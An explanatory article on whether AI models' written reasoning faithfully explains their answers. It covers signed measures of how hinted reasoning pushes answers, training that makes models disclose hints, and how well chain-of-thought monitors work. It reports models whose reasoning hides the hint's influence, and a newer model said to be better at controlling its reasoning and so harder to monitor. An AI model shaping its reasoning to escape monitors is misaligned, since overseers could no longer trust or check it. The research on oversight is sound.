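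When the reasoning ignores the metadata and argues for B but the model answers C, the reasoning does not explain the answer under either the disclosure or the causal standard, even though it affected the probability of C. A monitor may still be able to flag this case easily, because the reasoning and the answer visibly disagree. Reasoning can also lower the probability of C slightly without stating a conclusion, which makes the disagreement harder to see.

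Whether the reasoning explains the answer depends on both the sign of the indirect effect and the answer the model gave. If the model had answered B instead of the metadata's answer, C, reasoning that made C less likely would help explain that answer. On most OpenbookQA questions, Qwen-3-32B gave an answer other than the metadata's, so when the indirect effect is negative, its reasoning could be a good explanation on some questions and a poor one on others.

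When the reasoning mentions the hint, pasting that reasoning under the prompt without the hint is a poor test. An experimenter can instead keep the hinted prompt and replace the reasoning, which is also closer to the run being explained.

### How a test can hide the sign

Suppose an experimenter deletes the reasoning on 100 questions whose metadata hints that the answer is C, and 20 answers change. If all 20 change from C to something else, the reasoning had been pushing the model toward the hinted answer. If all 20 change to C, the reasoning had been pushing the model away from it. A test that counts any change gives a score of 20% in both cases.

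Zaman and Srivastava's dots test has a different limitation. They applied it only where the model had given the hinted answer, so it could not distinguish reasoning that opposed the hint from reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

The average effect across questions can also have the opposite sign from the effect on most of them. If the indirect effect is −0.08 on eight questions and +0.40 on two, the average is +0.016, even though the reasoning opposed the hint on eight of the ten. Zaman and Srivastava report the direct and indirect effects as averages, so their results do not show how many times Qwen's reasoning opposed the metadata.

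### Measuring the contribution of each step

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) developed a signed measure of how a reasoning step affects the answer. They cut a chain of thought before and after the step, let the model continue 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. They call the difference the step's advantage, which is positive if the step made that answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely.

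The text of a reasoning step is not enough to tell whether the step affects the answer. In two steps of one geometry solution, the model suggests that it may have made an error. One step did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

The researchers call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal anecdotes whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The trend was the same for anecdotes where the model had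 not already agreed with the hint.

Du and colleagues conclude that a hint can often make the reasoning process effectively deterministic. The hint may still act through the reasoning. Suppose every chain of thought the model writes with the hint in the prompt argues for the hinted verdict. The probability of that verdict is then close to 100% before the first step, so no step can raise it much. But any of those chains might also produce the hinted verdict when pasted under the prompt without the hint, which would be a large indirect effect. Du and colleagues make the related point that a logically necessary step has no advantage if the model would reliably get there anyway.

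The fall from 58% to 15% therefore shows that the hint usually settled the answer early, at least for one small model and one kind of question. Telling whether it did so directly or through the reasoning would require crossed pairings. The percentages also don't show whether a step raised or lowered the chance of the final answer, though the underlying measure does, because a step counts as consequential in either case.

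Du and colleagues prefer advantage to an older metric based on KL divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution of possible answers shifts. KL divergence does not distinguish a shift towards the final answer from a shift away from it, and changes among irrelevant answers can inflate it. In the planet example, a step arguing for B would probably have a negative advantage for C, while KL divergence would show only that the distribution had changed.

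They also had other models try to identify the consequential steps from the text of mathematics solutions. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum that sampling noise would allow. Models trained for the task reached roughly half that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with right answers. These results suggest that it is hard to tell by reading a chain of thought which parts produced the answer.

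### Training models to report hints

Hase and Potts tried to improve the reasoning itself with a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. The model answers a question with and without a hint. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the first model without this training rewrites the reasoning to state what effect the hint had. The researchers then train the first model towards the rewritten version and away from the original, repeating the process for up to six rounds.

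One question was how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A fake code comment marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b just stated that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, then wrote that the comment seemed physically wrong but that it would follow it anyway. The model's answer was still wrong, but a reader could now see why from its reasoning.

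On a set of logical inference questions, a monitor detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint the model had not seen in training, and to other sets of questions. Instructing models to be faithful worked much less well. For changes to the question other than hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points.

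The method has not been shown to work for hints that backfire. The rewriting instructions cover this case. They tell the model to argue for its usual answer and then say that it will disagree with the hint because the hint is there. But Hase and Potts switched off rewriting for such cases when they trained on ordinary hints, because the cases were rarer than chance changes in the answer between two runs.

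They did test hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A model that abandons the option is following the hint, so this is not backfire, but as with backfire, the model has to report that the prompt pushed it away from an answer. The monitoring score, which combines detections and false alarms, rose only from 53% to 57% with these hints, but from 34% to 72% with ordinary ones. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not apply what it learned to new questions.

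Passing the simulator's test does not show that the trained reasoning causes the answer. The rewritten examples contain strong arguments for the usual answer, followed by a statement that the model is switching to the hinted one. This statement makes the model's behaviour easy to predict, but the reward would be the same whether it caused the switch or only accompanied it. The method could therefore produce reasoning that meets the disclosure and observer standards without testing whether it meets the causal standard.

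### How reliable is monitoring now?

*Monitoring Monitorability* gave some reason for optimism in early 2026. It found that reading a model's reasoning worked better than watching its actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time. Models that cannot control their reasoning may also be unable to hide misbehaviour in it. OpenAI acknowledged that following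 such instructions is only a proxy for evading a monitor.

A newer model has weakened this reassurance. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as much better than its predecessor both at controlling its chain of thought and at working without one. OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability and says it did not directly train the model on what its reasoning should look like. If that is right, monitoring will get harder as models become more capable, which the commentary calls extremely bad news.

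The UK AI Security Institute judged in May 2026 that existing oversight techniques largely worked but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. It warned that the properties these techniques rely on, such as reasoning in text, may not last as developers build new systems, and that some of the pressures were already visible.

If models become less dependent on their written reasoning, the prompt's direct effect may determine more of their answers. A monitor would then have more reason to check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

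### What an evaluation should report

Li and colleagues propose that any claim about oversight should state which property it concerns, which text or internal data the researchers examined, and which links between the model's computation, reasoning, answer and monitor they tested. A conclusion holds only if the evidence supports every link it depends on. If the researchers assumed a link without testing it, the conclusion is conditional on that link.

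To claim that reasoning explains an answer, researchers need to show whether the reasoning pushed the model toward that answer or away from it. They should therefore use several chains of thought per question, report the signed direct and indirect effects for each question, and say how often the two effects were opposed. They should also report all four pairings of prompt and reasoning, because the effect of reasoning can change when the hint is present. If they excluded chains that mention the hint, they should report how many.

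They should also report whether the model answered straight after its thinking block or in a separate call, whether it could reason further, and what instructions it received. An effect is hard to interpret without these details, because gpt-oss-20b mostly followed its old reasoning under one set-up and the current passages under another.

Applied to Qwen-3-32B, this kind of report would separate four claims that are easy to run together:

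| Claim about Qwen's reasoning with the metadata hint | Status |
|---|---|
| The metadata changed many answers | Supported |
| Reasoning that did not mention the metadata affected the answer's probability | Supported under the plain prompt |
| That reasoning favoured the metadata's answer | Contradicted on average, unknown for individual questions |
| It had the same effect when the metadata was present | Assumed |
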